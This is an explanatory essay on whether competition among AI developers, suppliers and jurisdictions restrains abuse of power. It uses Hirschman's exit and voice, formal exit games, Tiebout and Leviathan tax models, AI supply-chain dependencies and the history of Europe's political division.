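# Competition among AI developers and jurisdictions as a check on power

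## What does it mean for competition to restrain an overseer?

People who hold power over others may use it with more restraint when those others can go to a rival. Economists and political theorists have made this argument about companies, city governments and kings, though they disagree over how far it holds. It can also be applied to artificial intelligence (AI). A small number of companies train the most capable AI systems, a few firms design and make the chips those systems need, and governments can inspect, license, buy from or punish all of them. Each of these parties has power over others, and nearly all are also subject to someone else's power.

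Suppose a translator pays a monthly fee for a chatbot. If the company that runs it starts selling her conversations to advertisers, she can cancel and open an account with a competitor the same afternoon. The company can't switch suppliers as easily. It trains its models in data centres rented from a cloud provider, and if the provider doubles the price, the company may need a year to find as much capacity elsewhere and adapt its software to different chips. The government of the translator's country is in a weaker position still. Its tax office runs on the company's model, the country has no developer or large data centre of its own, and every comparable model comes from the same foreign state. If that state orders its companies to stop serving foreign tax offices, the government can protest but has no comparable model to switch to.

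In another version of this case, the company sells nobody's conversations but refuses to help the translator break into a former client's e-mail. She can still cancel, and perhaps find a competitor that asks fewer questions, so the company stands to lose the same monthly fee as before. Her threat to leave, which protected her when the company was selling her data, now works against the former client.

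### Oversight, abuse and the ways out

Oversight means the power to inspect, limit or stop what an AI developer, user or system does. States, companies and auditors can all hold it, and much of the oversight people meet in daily life is private. *AI and Leviathan Part II*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that liberal democracies have mostly handed invasive monitoring and social regulation to competing private bodies rather than giving them up. Employers, credit bureaus and software companies impose conditions that would seem draconian coming from a state. An AI developer also exercises private oversight when it bans an account or trains its model to refuse a request. Competition matters to this argument because people put up with a private rule more easily when another firm has a different one.

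A power holder, such as a government, a developer, or a supplier of chips or cloud services, is a party that can make others worse off in a given relationship. One has to name the relationship because a company can have a lot of power over its users but little over its chip supplier.

Abuse of power is the use of a power for the holder's own benefit, or against critics, outside the purpose for which the holder received it. A regulator abuses its power if it delays a new model because the developer's chief executive insulted a minister, but not if it does so because tests showed the model to be dangerous. This definition can be hard to apply because the paperwork may look the same in both cases, purposes such as national security are broad, and the two sides in a dispute will seldom describe the purpose the same way.

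Someone unhappy with a power holder can try what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit or voice. Exit is leaving a supplier, employer or jurisdiction for another. Voice is trying to change the power holder's conduct from within, by complaint, vote, protest or lawsuit. A jurisdiction is a territory or body with its own power to make and enforce law, such as France, California or the European Union.

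Dependence is how much a power holder loses if those under it leave. This runs against ordinary speech, in which the translator depends on the chatbot company. For the question of restraint the other direction matters more. The company's dependence on her is one subscription; its dependence on a ministry with a hundred thousand staff accounts is a good deal larger. (For the customer's own need of the supplier, "reliance" will do.)

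### Two failures, one threat

Oversight can fail because the overseer abuses its power or because it is too weak to do the job. In *Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US constitution, James Madison wrote that "you must first enable the government to control the governed" and then oblige it to control itself.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe a free society as a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) could push a society out of this corridor on either side. The state could become a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AGI for surveillance and control, or an "absent Leviathan" that loses its legitimacy to private actors who also have AGI.

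Developers and auditors, like states, can abuse their power as overseers or be too weak in using it. A developer oversees its users. It abuses that position if it reads the chats of a journalist who is investigating it, and its oversight is too weak if anyone can get instructions for a nerve agent by rewording a request. An auditor may abuse its access by passing a client's secrets to a competitor, or may be too weak and approve whatever the client submits.

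A developer's threat to leave a jurisdiction can deter both abuse by an overseer and legitimate oversight. Suppose a developer tells a government it will move abroad unless inspectors stop asking for its files. If the inspectors meant to hand the files to a competitor with friends in the ministry, the threat protects the developer from abuse. If they were investigating whether a model helps people make weapons, the same threat may end oversight that the public needs. The threat works because the government would lose jobs, tax revenue and prestige, and those losses would be the same whatever the inspectors' motives.

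Companies do threaten to move away from strict rules, or at least make predictions that sound like threats. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) reports that industry warns compliance costs will drive AI development to less restrictive jurisdictions, while civil society groups document the harms AI already causes. A legislator can learn something from the industry warning about what a rule costs the company, but little about whether the rule is a good one.

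Competition is also a lopsided check because only the people under an overseer can leave, while weak oversight often exposes other people. For example, a translator who wants to read a former client's e-mail can cancel her AI subscription, but the client has no subscription to cancel.

Some theorists assume that governments will generally use whatever discretion they have to the disadvantage of the people. The economist Pierre Salmon describes this view, which Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan developed in 1980, in *Horizontal competition in multilevel governmental settings* (2013). If it is right, rivalry among governments is welcome simply because it reduces their discretion. But if governments use some of that discretion for necessary work, it also matters which part the rivalry removes.

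### Leaving, comparing, blocking

A rival can restrain a power holder by taking in those who leave it, by giving the public something to compare it with, or by obstructing it.

When most people speak of competition, they mean that people or firms leave. Salmon, who writes about governments, gives two reasons why its effect is hard to see. A government that never loses a firm or a taxpayer may still be under pressure, because it knows which decisions would set off departures and avoids them. He calls this latent competition, and it means that counting departures will understate the restraint. On the other hand, people and firms choose whole packages. A jurisdiction with heavy rules on working conditions may keep its companies if labour costs or taxes are lower there, so rivalry leaves it more freedom over any single rule than one might expect. The same presumably applies to chatbots, since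 users may accept bad privacy terms to get a better model.

Comparison, which economists call yardstick competition, can restrain an overseer even where nobody is able to move. *Incumbent behavior* (Besley and Case, 1995) models this for taxes. Voters have trouble telling whether the politician in office serves them or himself, so they compare him with politicians in other jurisdictions, and each incumbent has to watch the others' tax rates as well as his own. In Salmon's version, a higher authority makes the comparison instead of the voters. In AI, a legislator might ask why one developer publishes the results of its safety tests and another does not. But comparison works through voice, so it has an effect only if somebody with a vote, a budget or a legal power over the laggard acts on the answer.

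Leaving and comparing can also interfere with each other. If fear of departures leads every government to set the same low tax rate, voters learn nothing from comparing rates, and a wasteful government becomes harder to spot.

Madison's own remedy was blocking. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote. He argued that the officials of each branch need the constitutional means and personal motives to resist the others, and should depend on them as little as possible for their appointment and pay. A court can strike down a ministry's order, or a competition authority can forbid a cloud provider to cut off a smaller rival, without anyone leaving or making comparisons. A company can also block a government by refusing to build what the government wants or by suing it.

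Madison's condition of independence matters for AI because would-be rivals often invest in each other. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records, for example, that Amazon, which rents out computing capacity and also provides its own models, agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in the developer Anthropic. Firms linked by an investment that large may have the means to resist each other but lack the motive.

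These forms of restraint differ in how well they separate abuse from necessary work. Leaving punishes an overseer for whatever the leaver disliked, whether or not it was abuse. Comparisons between overseers depend on what is measured. A lax regulator looks good on fees and delays but bad on accidents, which may come years later. A court can be more precise than someone who leaves, because it can strike down one abusive order and keep the rest of a regulator's work in place. But a rival with a veto can block an order the public needed as easily as an abusive one.

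### Who has power over whom in AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. A compute holder owns or rents the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. The two overlap, since some frontier developers own data centres and others rent them. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers that make up the model, and run it without further permission from the developer. Other models stay on machines that the developer or its cloud partners control, and customers send requests to those machines.

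Cen and colleagues treat the industry as a network of organisations, where one is upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work. They used public documents to identify about 4,500 organisations and more than 37,000 links among them. Far upstream, Nvidia and AMD design chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds the machines used to make them. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computing capacity. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral provide models, which other firms build into products that businesses and consumers use. Whoever controls a scarce input has power over those who rely on it, and writers on the subject mention computing capacity most often. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) argues that control over computing capacity affects who can develop advanced models,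 who can deploy them at scale, and who continues to need an outside provider.

Leaving means something different at each link:

| Power holder | Who is under it | What it can do | What leaving would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Cloud provider | Ration supply, raise prices | Buying another firm's chips or designing its own, and adapting software to them; the same few factories may still make them |
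| Cloud provider | Developer | Raise prices, limit capacity, end the contract | Moving training and customer traffic to another cloud, or building data centres |
| Developer | Business customer | Change prices or terms, withdraw a model | Connecting its products to another model and testing them again, or running an open-weight model |
| Developer | User | Read conversations, refuse requests, close accounts | Opening an account elsewhere, perhaps without the old history |
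| Business customer | Its own clients and staff | Use AI to decide on loans, hiring or shifts | Changing bank or employer, since they never chose the model |
| Government | Chip maker, cloud provider or developer | Inspect, license, fine, forbid, stop buying | Moving staff, headquarters or plant abroad, or withdrawing from the market |
| Government | Business customer or user | Restrict uses, ban a service, monitor, punish | Relocating or emigrating, or reaching a foreign service from home |
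| Foreign supplier, or the state above it | Government | Cut off chips, cloud services or models | Buying from another state's companies, or building an industry at home |

In the middle rows, a customer's size matters a good deal. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), large enterprise customers can notably influence the providers of models and infrastructure, whereas individual consumers shape the industry through their collective behaviour. Losing a bank therefore affects a developer much more than losing one translator. But providers that bundle developer tools and deployment systems with their models can lock in the firms that build on them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe a similar process inside organisations, which redesign their procedures around an AI system's outputs and train staff to work with it, until removing the system would disrupt everything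 around it. So the customers whose departure would hurt a developer most may also find it hardest to leave.

Governments can act on any of these links, and sometimes on a link between two foreign companies. In one entry in Cen and colleagues' data, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026. Both companies were willing, but the deal depended on Nvidia getting permission to sell its H200 chip in China. In another entry, a government acted on a supplier in the name of competition. In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, including its AI features, which allows the authority to consider stricter rules for it.

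Computing power gives governments an unusually effective way to control AI development. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses Sastry and colleagues' 2024 argument that a state can detect computing power, measure it and deny people access to it, and that a handful of firms control its production. Cloud providers can keep records, verify what customers do and enforce export controls for the state. A developer that switches cloud providers within the same jurisdiction may get a better price but still face the same government rule.

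A firm that has downloaded an open-weight model doesn't need to switch developers to escape the developer's oversight, which largely ends with the download. The developer can no longer raise the model's price, read the firm's traffic or take the model away, but it also can't stop the firm from using the model to do harm. Anyone who wants to run a large model at scale still has to own or rent the chips, and so stays within reach of the firms that supply them and of the governments with authority over those firms.

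## When does the threat to leave change a power holder's conduct?

A firm that has downloaded an open-weight model can leave the developer, while a ministry with only foreign suppliers may have no alternative to them. But the ability to leave doesn't alone determine how well either will fare. Some power holders let people leave without changing their conduct, and a few welcome the departures.

### Why a bad manager may welcome a rival

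Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) asks what makes managers notice and reverse an organisation's decline, such as when a firm's product gets worse or a school stops teaching well. Economists tended to study exit, where customers leave and the lost revenue makes managers look for the cause, while political scientists tended to study voice, where members complain. Hirschman thought each group was neglecting the response the other studied. He added loyalty, a member's attachment to the organisation, to explain why people choose one response over the other. A loyal member puts off leaving and has a reason to complain in the meantime, and the managers have a reason to listen because she could still leave.

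Exit also has to come at the right pace. If customers never notice the decline, the managers get no warning, but if they all leave at once, the firm fails before anyone can repair it. Hirschman therefore thought a firm did best with a mixture of alert customers, whose departure warns the managers, and inert ones, whose money keeps the firm in business while it recovers.

Alert customers are often the ones who would have complained if they had stayed. Hirschman studied the Nigerian railways and concluded that competition from lorries for long-distance freight had helped to keep the service bad. The shippers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, and they were the people most likely to have made trouble had they stayed. The railway lost money when they left, but the managers hardly felt the loss because the public treasury would cover it.

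Hirschman called a manager in this position a lazy monopolist. Such a manager wants a quiet life, whereas the textbook monopolist squeezes customers for profit. A little competition helps the lazy monopolist by drawing away the most troublesome customers. He saw something similar in public schools whose most demanding parents move their children to private ones, and in governments that let their opponents go into exile. A chatbot company would be just as comfortable if the few users who read its privacy terms all left for a rival.

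Competition can also fail when all the rivals share a fault. Each firm's unhappy customers then move to the others, every firm gains about as many as it loses, and no manager sees revenue fall. If there were only one firm, the same people would have to complain. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) presents a related result from a formal model in which customers are more likely to complain in concentrated markets.

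Hirschman later decided that he had underrated voice. In an essay with the same title as his book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he recalled that he had generally treated exit as free, except where loyalty was present, and voice as costly, which had "tipped the scales against voice". He now argued that the cost of voice sometimes turns into a benefit, as when people enjoy going to protests.

His scheme has proved hard to test. *Exit, voice and loyalty* (2000), a review of the research that followed, called the results somewhat disappointing. It blamed the apparent simplicity of the three terms, each of which covers several things that researchers need to separate before measuring them.

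### A game of taking, complaining and leaving

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's ideas into a game between a citizen and a state. Hirschman treated decline as an accident that managers would want to correct if they knew of it, but in the game the state has harmed the citizen on purpose. The game also treats loyalty as a behavior rather than a feeling. A loyal citizen is one who stays and carries on as before, perhaps because she can do nothing else.

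Before the game begins, the state has taken a benefit from the citizen, for example through a new tax or by removing a civil right. The benefit is worth 1, and all other values are measured relative to it. The citizen gets E if she leaves and 0 if she stays and accepts the loss. If she uses voice, she loses c in time, money or risk of punishment. Her staying is worth L to the state, because she pays taxes, invests or supports the people in office.

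| What happens | Citizen gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| She complains and the state returns the benefit | 1 − c | L |
| She complains, the state ignores her and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She complains, the state ignores her and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

Each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do next, so the analysis starts with the last decision. Suppose the citizen has complained and the state has ignored her. She has already lost c by complaining, whatever she does next. She compares E − c, her payoff from leaving, with −c, her payoff from staying, and leaves if E is greater than 0. Clark and colleagues call this a credible exit threat.

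The state chooses its reply knowing what she will do next. If E is 0 or less, she will stay whatever the state does. Ignoring her brings it 1 + L and giving way brings only L, so it ignores her, however large L is. If E is above 0, she will leave unless the state gives way, so ignoring her brings it 1 and giving way brings L. The state therefore gives way only if she is willing to leave (E > 0) and her staying is worth more to it than what it took from her (L > 1).

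If either condition fails, the citizen would only lose c by complaining, so her first move is to leave if E is above 0 and otherwise to stay and keep quiet. If both hold, she gets 1 − c by complaining and E by leaving, so she complains as long as E is no more than 1 − c.

For example, a citizen might have E = 0.3 and c = 0.2 in a state with L = 1.5. If the state ignored her, she would leave and the state would keep 1. Giving way brings it 1.5, so it gives way. Voice succeeds, and she ends up with 0.8 instead of the 0.3 she could have had by leaving at once.

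If only L changes, to 0.5, giving way would bring the state 0.5 and ignoring her would bring it 1. She foresees that a complaint would fail and leave her with 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so she leaves at once and gets 0.3. Her good alternative protects her from part of the loss but doesn't change the state's conduct.

In the third case L is 1.5 again, so the state depends on her as much as in the first case. But E is −0.2, so leaving would be worse for her than accepting the loss. The state could therefore ignore a complaint and still keep both her and the benefit, worth 2.5 in all. She knows that complaining would again reduce her payoff by 0.2, leaving her with −0.2, so she stays and says nothing.

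Hirschman wrote in 1970 that people often decide whether to leave by looking at the prospects for voice. Clark and colleagues argue that he had the logic backwards, since the prospects for voice depend on whether people can leave. Even when both conditions hold, the citizen may not complain. If E = 0.9, c = 0.2 and L = 1.5, for example, she would get 0.8 by complaining and 0.9 by leaving. Clark and colleagues use this to explain why wealthy people under repressive governments often emigrate although they might have forced a concession. The same thing happens in Hirschman's railway example, where the people with the best alternatives are the first to stop arguing.

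A longer version of the game addresses why a state would take a benefit from someone who can make it give the benefit back. The state first decides whether to take the benefit, and it loses something whenever the citizen uses voice. If L is above 1, the state doesn't take the benefit from a citizen who can credibly threaten to leave, and it gets L. If it took the benefit, it would get 1 if she left, or L minus the cost of the quarrel if she used voice. A state with L of 1 or less takes the benefit from everybody, and any state takes it from those who can't leave. These are the conditions for Salmon's latent competition.

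It also means that an observer can learn little from a citizen's silence. She may say nothing because the state already does what she wants, or because she has no hope that it will. Clark and colleagues give East Germany as an example. Its citizens looked loyal for decades, and most observers thought the government was stable and fairly independent of them. Once Hungary opened its border to Austria in May 1989, East Germans had a way out. They held mass protests in the streets, and it became clear that the government had depended on them all along.

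The condition that E must exceed 0 is too strict for some kinds of voice. Clark and colleagues assume that a complaint does the state the same harm whether or not the state gives way. That may be true of a protest, but a court can fine a ministry every day until it complies. Suppose the fines total k and the citizen can't leave. The state gets L if it gives way and 1 + L − k if it doesn't, so it gives way if k is greater than 1. The game therefore describes voice without enforcement, and Madison's kind of blocking can protect people whom competition doesn't.

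In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, an organisation's leaders can prevent exit by choosing the right policy. Voice means taking part in that choice rather than just complaining about it. Members give something up to take part, but they get a share of what everyone gains when members stay.

### What the state gives up first

The citizen in the game need not have had a right to the benefit. Clark and colleagues note that the state may have taken away her ability to gain an unfair advantage over others, in which case there is "nothing inherently good" about the state giving way. They add that people often praise officials for ignoring special interests.

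A government gives way to a threat to leave when it would lose more from the departure than it gains from the thing in dispute. Suppose a government would lose 15 if a developer left, in whatever unit it uses to weigh jobs and votes. An inspection programme is worth 10 to it, since many of the people the programme protects live abroad and the rest hardly know it exists. Pressing the developer to cut off a hostile newspaper is worth 30. A threat to leave would then end the inspections but not the pressure to cut off the newspaper. The threat could instead end the abuse and spare the inspections if, for instance, the abuse were a petty favour to a minister's friend and voters cared a lot about safety. But I see no general reason why a government would give up the abuse first, and if it needs the abuse to stay in office, I would expect it to give that up last.

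### When one side is guessing

So far we have assumed that both sides know E and L. In practice, the citizen has to guess how much the state needs her, and the state has to guess whether she would leave.

A citizen with a credible threat to leave thinks the state is dependent with probability p. If she complains, she gets 1 − c when she is right and E − c when she is wrong. Complaining is better than leaving at once, which gives her E, if p is greater than c / (1 − E). With E = 0.3 and c = 0.2, she should complain if she thinks the probability is above about 29%. Some citizens who complain will have guessed wrong, and Clark and colleagues use such mistakes to explain why citizens make public demands that governments ignore, even though they would not have made them had they known the answer.

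The state's guess about whether a threat to leave is real matters more for AI, because companies have a strong reason to overstate their readiness to go. Suppose the state knows its own L and, after hearing the complaint, believes the threat is real with probability q. Giving way brings it L. Ignoring the complaint brings 1 if the threat is real and 1 + L if it is a bluff. The state therefore does better by giving way when q is greater than 1/L. With L = 1.5, it needs to be about 67% sure that the threat is real, but with L = 5, just over 20% is enough. A very dependent government will therefore give in even to threats it thinks are probably empty. A developer with no intention of moving can take advantage of this, whether it is resisting abuse or an ordinary safety inspection.

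### Towns that compete for residents

The economist Charles Tiebout argued in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) that people reveal which public goods they want when they choose where to live. He was responding to economists who thought governments couldn't find out what people would pay for goods such as parks and street lighting, because anyone can enjoy them while pretending not to want them. In Tiebout's account, parents move to a town with high taxes and good schools, pensioners choose one with low taxes and no schools, and both get what they want without outvoting each other. Helsley (2003), in *Urban Political Economics*, describes mobility in this tradition as a substitute for politics.

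Tiebout's model makes demanding assumptions. Residents move freely to whichever town suits them best, know what every town charges and provides, and live on dividends, so no job ties them down. There are many towns, and what one town does neither helps nor harms its neighbours. Each set of services has a number of residents at which it is cheapest per head. Towns below that size try to attract people, and larger ones try to keep them out.

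Several of these assumptions are plainly untrue of AI. A model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers may harm people far from the place that licensed it, and there are far fewer frontier developers than American suburbs. In *Multijurisdictional economies, the Tiebout Hypothesis, and sorting*, Wooders (1999) qualifies the hypothesis, stating that competition for residents gives a nearly optimal result when it is efficient to have several jurisdictions.

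Another, less discussed limitation is that the towns in Tiebout's model have no motive to exploit anybody. They try only to reach the right size, so his argument is mainly about matching services to tastes. To test whether competition restrains abuse of power, a model has to include a government with a motive to abuse it.

Later economists put politics back into the model, mostly by adding voters. In the models Helsley reviews, the number of towns is fixed, residents vote on taxes and services, and households sort by income, with richer households in the towns that provide more. Only a household whose income is at the boundary between two groups is indifferent between two neighbouring towns. The others would move only after a bigger change in policy, so a town can get somewhat worse without losing most of its residents.

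Free movement can also cause waste. Calabrese, Epple and Romano found that when towns raise money through property taxes, a single central government is often more efficient than many local ones. Poorer households crowd into richer towns and live in small homes, so they pay less tax but use the same services as everyone else.

People's ability to leave might stop a government from redistributing income. Helsley reports the traditional view that a town can't redistribute if its residents are mobile, because generous policies drive out the rich people who pay for them. But he also cites a 1991 model by Epple and Romer in which some local redistribution survives even though residents can move.

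### A government that wants only revenue

In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Brennan and Buchanan assumed a badly motivated government, one that tries to collect as much revenue as the constitution allows. They called it Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's book on the absolute state. They saw the mobility of people and capital as a partial substitute for constitutional limits on taxation, so they distrusted arrangements that let governments act together like a cartel.

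A simple formula shows how much mobility restrains such a government. Let t be the share of the tax base (income or capital, say) that the government takes, and B the base if it took nothing. As t rises, people move some of the base away or stop producing it. Suppose what remains is B(1 − t)^e, where e measures how readily the base shrinks. If e is 4, a 1% fall in the share people keep (1 − t) reduces the base by about 4%.

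Revenue is then

R = tB(1 − t)^e.

To find the largest revenue, differentiate with respect to t and set the result to zero:

B(1 − t)^(e − 1) × [(1 − t) − et] = 0.

For any t below 1 the term in brackets has to be zero. That gives 1 = t(1 + e), or

t = 1 / (1 + e).

The government takes 67% when the base is fairly immobile (e = 0.5) and 20% when it is mobile (e = 4). Its revenue falls from about 38% of the original base to about 8%. Returning to the 67% rate would not recover the lost revenue, because it would drive away nearly all of the mobile base and bring in less than 1% of the original base.

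The rate reaches zero only if e is infinite. A government facing very mobile taxpayers still takes as much as it can get, and it spends none of the 20% on them unless it has to. The value of e also depends on what other governments do. If they all raise their rates together, people gain little by moving, and e falls for all of them.

The formula assumes one rate for everybody. A ruler who can tell mobile people from immobile ones collects more by charging each group its own rate. Suppose half the base is mobile, with e = 4, and half is immobile, with e = 0.5. The ruler takes 20% from the mobile half and 67% from the immobile half, so the mobile half's ability to leave does not lower the rate for the rest.

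A law that requires equal treatment does little for people who can't leave if the two groups are the same size. The best single rate for the ruler is then about 62%. He lets almost all of the mobile base go and concentrates on those who have to stay. But if the mobile group starts with nine-tenths of the base, the best single rate is about 24%, and the immobile tenth pays that instead of 67%. People who can't leave gain a good deal from sharing a rule with people who can, provided the mobile group is large enough that the ruler doesn't want to lose it. A chatbot company's standard terms would protect customers who can't leave in the same way, but they would lose that protection if the company negotiated separate contracts with its largest customers.

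Clark and colleagues see this pattern in real governments. Capital generally moves more easily than labour, so owners of capital get more of what they want, even from a government that needs both equally. They suggest this is one reason the US government rescued the banks quickly in 2008 but helped the car manufacturers slowly and reluctantly. The example isn't decisive, because a run of bank failures could have stopped payments throughout the economy within days. The government may therefore have depended more on the banks (a larger L), in addition to the banks having a better exit option (a better E).

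### What competition cannot reach

*The Implications of Competition among Jurisdictions* (1981), by Dennis Epple and Allan Zelenitz, presents a model in which governments can exploit residents even when the residents move freely among many towns. Each town's government tries to keep as much as it can of the difference between its taxes and the cost of its services. Adding towns restrains the governments more, but even with a very large number they can still enrich themselves, because residents can't take their land with them when they move.

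Suppose a flat in one of thousands of towns costs a tenant $1,000 a month including tax, the same as a similar flat anywhere else. The town then adds a tax of $100 a month and provides nothing in return. No tenant will pay $1,100, so the landlord has to cut the rent by $100. The tenants are as well off as before, but the landlord pays for the abuse. He can't move the land, and if he sells it, buyers will offer less because of the tax.

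The town does face a limit, because landlords build and repair less as they keep less of the rent. The Leviathan formula applies here too, leaving aside the cost of services. If s measures how strongly the supply of housing responds to the share of the rent that landlords keep, the town does best by taking 1/(1 + s) of the rent. With s = 1.5, that is 40%. The formula doesn't include the number of towns, so adding more towns wouldn't change this share.

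Tiebout's model does need politics, then, because landowners can't restrain the town by leaving and have to use votes or courts. A similar problem arises wherever people can't move part of what they own. A company can copy a model's parameters to another country in hours, but it can't move a finished data centre or its connection to the power grid. A government may therefore offer generous terms until the data centre is built and worse ones afterwards.

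### Conditions for exit to restrain a power holder

Taken together, these models suggest that the threat to leave will restrain abuse when five conditions hold.

1. People have a better alternative. The rival has to be better in the respect that drives them out. Someone who leaves a chatbot company because it reads her conversations gains nothing if the next company reads them too.

2. They can afford the move. The E of the game is what remains after the cost of moving. If a rival's service is worth 0.7 and switching costs 0.4, E is 0.3. Should the supplier manage to raise the switching cost to 0.8, E becomes −0.1 and the threat is gone, though the rival is as good as ever. Power holders know this. Clark and colleagues interpret the Berlin Wall as the act of a government that had realised how much it needed its citizens.

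3. The power holder is dependent on them. It has to lose more from their departure than it gains from the abuse, after counting any replacements. A company with a waiting list, or one whose investors cover its losses as the treasury covered those of the Nigerian railways, may not care who leaves.

4. They know about the abuse. Tiebout simply assumed this, but nobody leaves over a secret. The power holder also has to work out why people left, and a cancelled subscription doesn't explain itself. A company that loses users over privacy may conclude that its prices are too high.

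5. The harm falls on those able to leave. Otherwise the power holder can spare the mobile and take from the rest, as the ruler with two tax rates does. And if the harm falls on outsiders, such as the translator's former client, the other four conditions can work against them, since they also help a customer who wants laxer rules.

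## Did rivalry among states restrain rulers in the past?

Europe never again had a single government after the fall of Rome, and several eighteenth-century writers thought this had made its rulers milder. They described the threat to leave two hundred years before economists modeled it. But some were thinking of money moving across borders, others of books or fugitives, and evidence about one of these doesn't always apply to the others.

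### Money, books and fugitives

According to the Montesquieu scholar Céline Spector, Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) credited the bill of exchange with allowing persecuted Jews to put their wealth beyond the reach of any one ruler and so to escape violence. A bill of exchange is a written order to pay a sum to someone in another place, so a merchant could use one to move his fortune across a border without carrying gold. Once capital could flee, the ruthlessness people had admired in Machiavelli's prince became imprudent, because a king who robbed his merchants would gain once and then lose their trade. This is the argument about a mobile tax base, and it has the same limit, since a bill of exchange could not move land.

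David Hume was more interested in ideas. Marginal Revolution's *Hume on the Rise And Progress of the Arts And Sciences* (2022) quotes his claim that small states help learning "by stopping the progress of authority as well as that of power". He meant the authority of reputation, which he thought could stifle free enquiry as thoroughly as a king could. Neighbouring states that trade are also jealous of each other, so they examine each other's verdicts on taste and reasoning before accepting them. This doesn't require anyone to move, so it is closer to yardstick competition than to exit.

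Liberty Fund's *Edward Gibbon gloomily observed that in a unified empire like the Roman* reproduces Gibbon's 1776 description of a man who had offended the emperor: "To resist was fatal, and it was impossible to fly." The man was surrounded by a vast expanse of land and sea, which he couldn't hope to cross without being caught and sent back. Gibbon contrasted this with the Europe of his own day, where a tyrant's victim could find refuge in another country and the tyrant had to consider the example of other kings and the danger from his enemies.

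Historians later turned these remarks into an explanation of why Europe grew rich, as Eric Jones did in *The European Miracle* (1981). *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) summarises two later versions. Joel Mokyr argued in 2016 that political division gave Europe a competitive "market for ideas", in which no ruler could silence a thinker everywhere. Walter Scheidel argued in 2019 that division kept any one government from shutting down innovation, and that the pressure of war made governments improve their institutions.

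Scholars and printers did take advantage of the borders between states. Thomas Hobbes, fearing Parliament, left England for Paris in 1640 and wrote *Leviathan* there. The Inquisition held Galileo under house arrest near Florence, but his manuscript of *Two New Sciences* reached Leiden, in the Protestant Dutch Republic, where a printer published it in 1638.

Galileo's case supports Mokyr better than it supports Gibbon. The book survived, but fear of Dutch printers did not make the Inquisition release its author or treat the next one more gently. A refuge can defeat a ruler's purpose without changing how he behaves. The same happened on a much larger scale in 1685, when Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France and forbade ordinary Protestants to emigrate. Well over a hundred thousand left anyway, and the Dutch, the English and the ruler of Brandenburg welcomed them. The refugees were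 better off for having somewhere to go, but Louis did not restore toleration, because he cared more about religious unity than about their taxes and skills.

### Could geography have kept Europe divided?

Even if European rulers were milder, division may not have been the reason. Perhaps nobles, cities and bishops were already strong enough to restrain kings, and this kept Europe divided by stopping any king from building an empire. The answer depends partly on why Europe stayed divided. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tested whether geography could explain it.

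The simulation divides the world's land, except Antarctica, into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, or about a day's walk. It starts in 1000 BCE with every hexagon as a separate state, and runs for 500 rounds of five years each, ending in 1500 CE.

In each round a hexagon may come into conflict with a neighbour, and the chance of this rises with the productivity of its farmland. If the neighbour belongs to a different state, the two states fight. State *i* beats state *j* with probability

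P = [Yi / (Yi + Yj)] × [1 / (1 + g)],

where Yi and Yj are the total productivity of each state's land, and g measures how much mountains, heat or cold hinder conquest. On easy ground g is 0, so a state with three times its enemy's resources wins 75% of the time. At the 90th percentile of ruggedness g is 2. The stronger state then wins only 25% of the time and the weaker one about 8%, and two-thirds of the wars end with no conquest at all. The winner takes only the hexagon in dispute. Hexagons on a border can also secede, and they do so more often where the terrain is difficult and the state has a long frontier.

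To measure unity, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues squared each state's share of a region's land and added up the squares. This index is 1 if one state holds all the land and 0.2 if five states hold equal shares. They ran the simulation 30 times. On average, China's index passed 0.5 after about 300 rounds, which corresponds to the year 500, and came close to 1 by the end. Europe's index was still as low as 0.2.

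Philip Hoffman objected to geographical explanations of Europe's political division because China is more mountainous than Europe. More than 33% of China's traditional farming area lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6% of Europe's. The simulation by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggests that the location of the mountains is what matters. Europe's ranges cut off Spain and Italy from France, whereas China's lie mostly in the south and west and leave a large, fertile northern plain open to a single conqueror. When the researchers removed every obstacle to conquest, Europe unified, though later than China. Making all farmland equally productive while keeping the obstacles hardly changed the results. The two regions unified at a similar pace only when the researchers both removed the obstacles and made farmland equally productive.

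Victoria Hui had made a different objection, that neither China's unity nor Europe's division was bound to happen. The simulation allows for luck in war, so it produces probabilities rather than a single history. Still, it makes China more united than it was. One government ruled China in only 1,142 of the 2,132 years from 221 BCE to 1911.

Geography, then, could have kept Europe divided even without strong nobles or free cities. This makes the reverse explanation, that they kept Europe divided, less necessary, but doesn't rule it out. The simulation can't show whether division restrained rulers, because its states have no tax policy and its inhabitants never cross a border to escape a ruler.

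### Rulers who competed for land

*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) includes taxes in its model and emphasises invaders rather than mountains. China faced one severe threat, from steppe nomads to its north, while Europe faced weaker threats from several sides, including from Vikings, Magyars and Arabs.

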